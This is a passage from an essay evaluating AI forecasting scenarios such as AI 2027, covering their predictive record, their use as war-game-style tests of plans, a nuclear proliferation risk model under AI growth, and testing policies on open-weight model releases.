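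A scenario can also look like a firmer forecast than its authors intended. In *AI 2027*, AGI arrives in the year its authors thought most likely. But when they published it, their median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2035, so they thought AGI would probably come later than in the story. They first explained this in a footnote, then moved the explanation to the foreword to prevent misunderstandings.

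### Scenarios as tests of plans

Defenders of scenarios answer that a story can be useful without being likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Writing down every step made them notice questions they would have missed in a general argument. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

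This defence covers only part of *AI 2027*, because its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". In 2021 Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wrote a shorter scenario that foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though it got many other things wrong. One success doesn't show that scenarios in general predict well, since people are more likely to remember the authors who were right.

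*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. It placed OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, which is close to the gaps measured in 2026. It also described China starting to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but in December DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai still look like separate competitors.

Allison and Herzog model the risk of nuclear proliferation under limited, disruptive and transformative growth in AI. With limited growth and no special effort to improve detection, the model gives a 16 percent chance that a state breaks out towards a bomb within ten years. A "moonshot" investment in detection offsets the added danger from moderate AI growth. With transformative growth, governments would also need to govern AI growth itself. The percentages depend on doubtful inputs, including how readily states exploit weak detection, but the comparison suggests that better detection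 may not be enough.

Governments could test release policies in the same way. A ministry that relies on Chinese open weights could plan for the next model never being released. A government that relies on closed models could assume that an equivalent appears online six months later, and check whether its defences would be ready. If a scenario is meant to test plans, leaving out open models is a more serious fault, because a plan that works in *AI 2027* has not been tested against the publication of a dangerous model.
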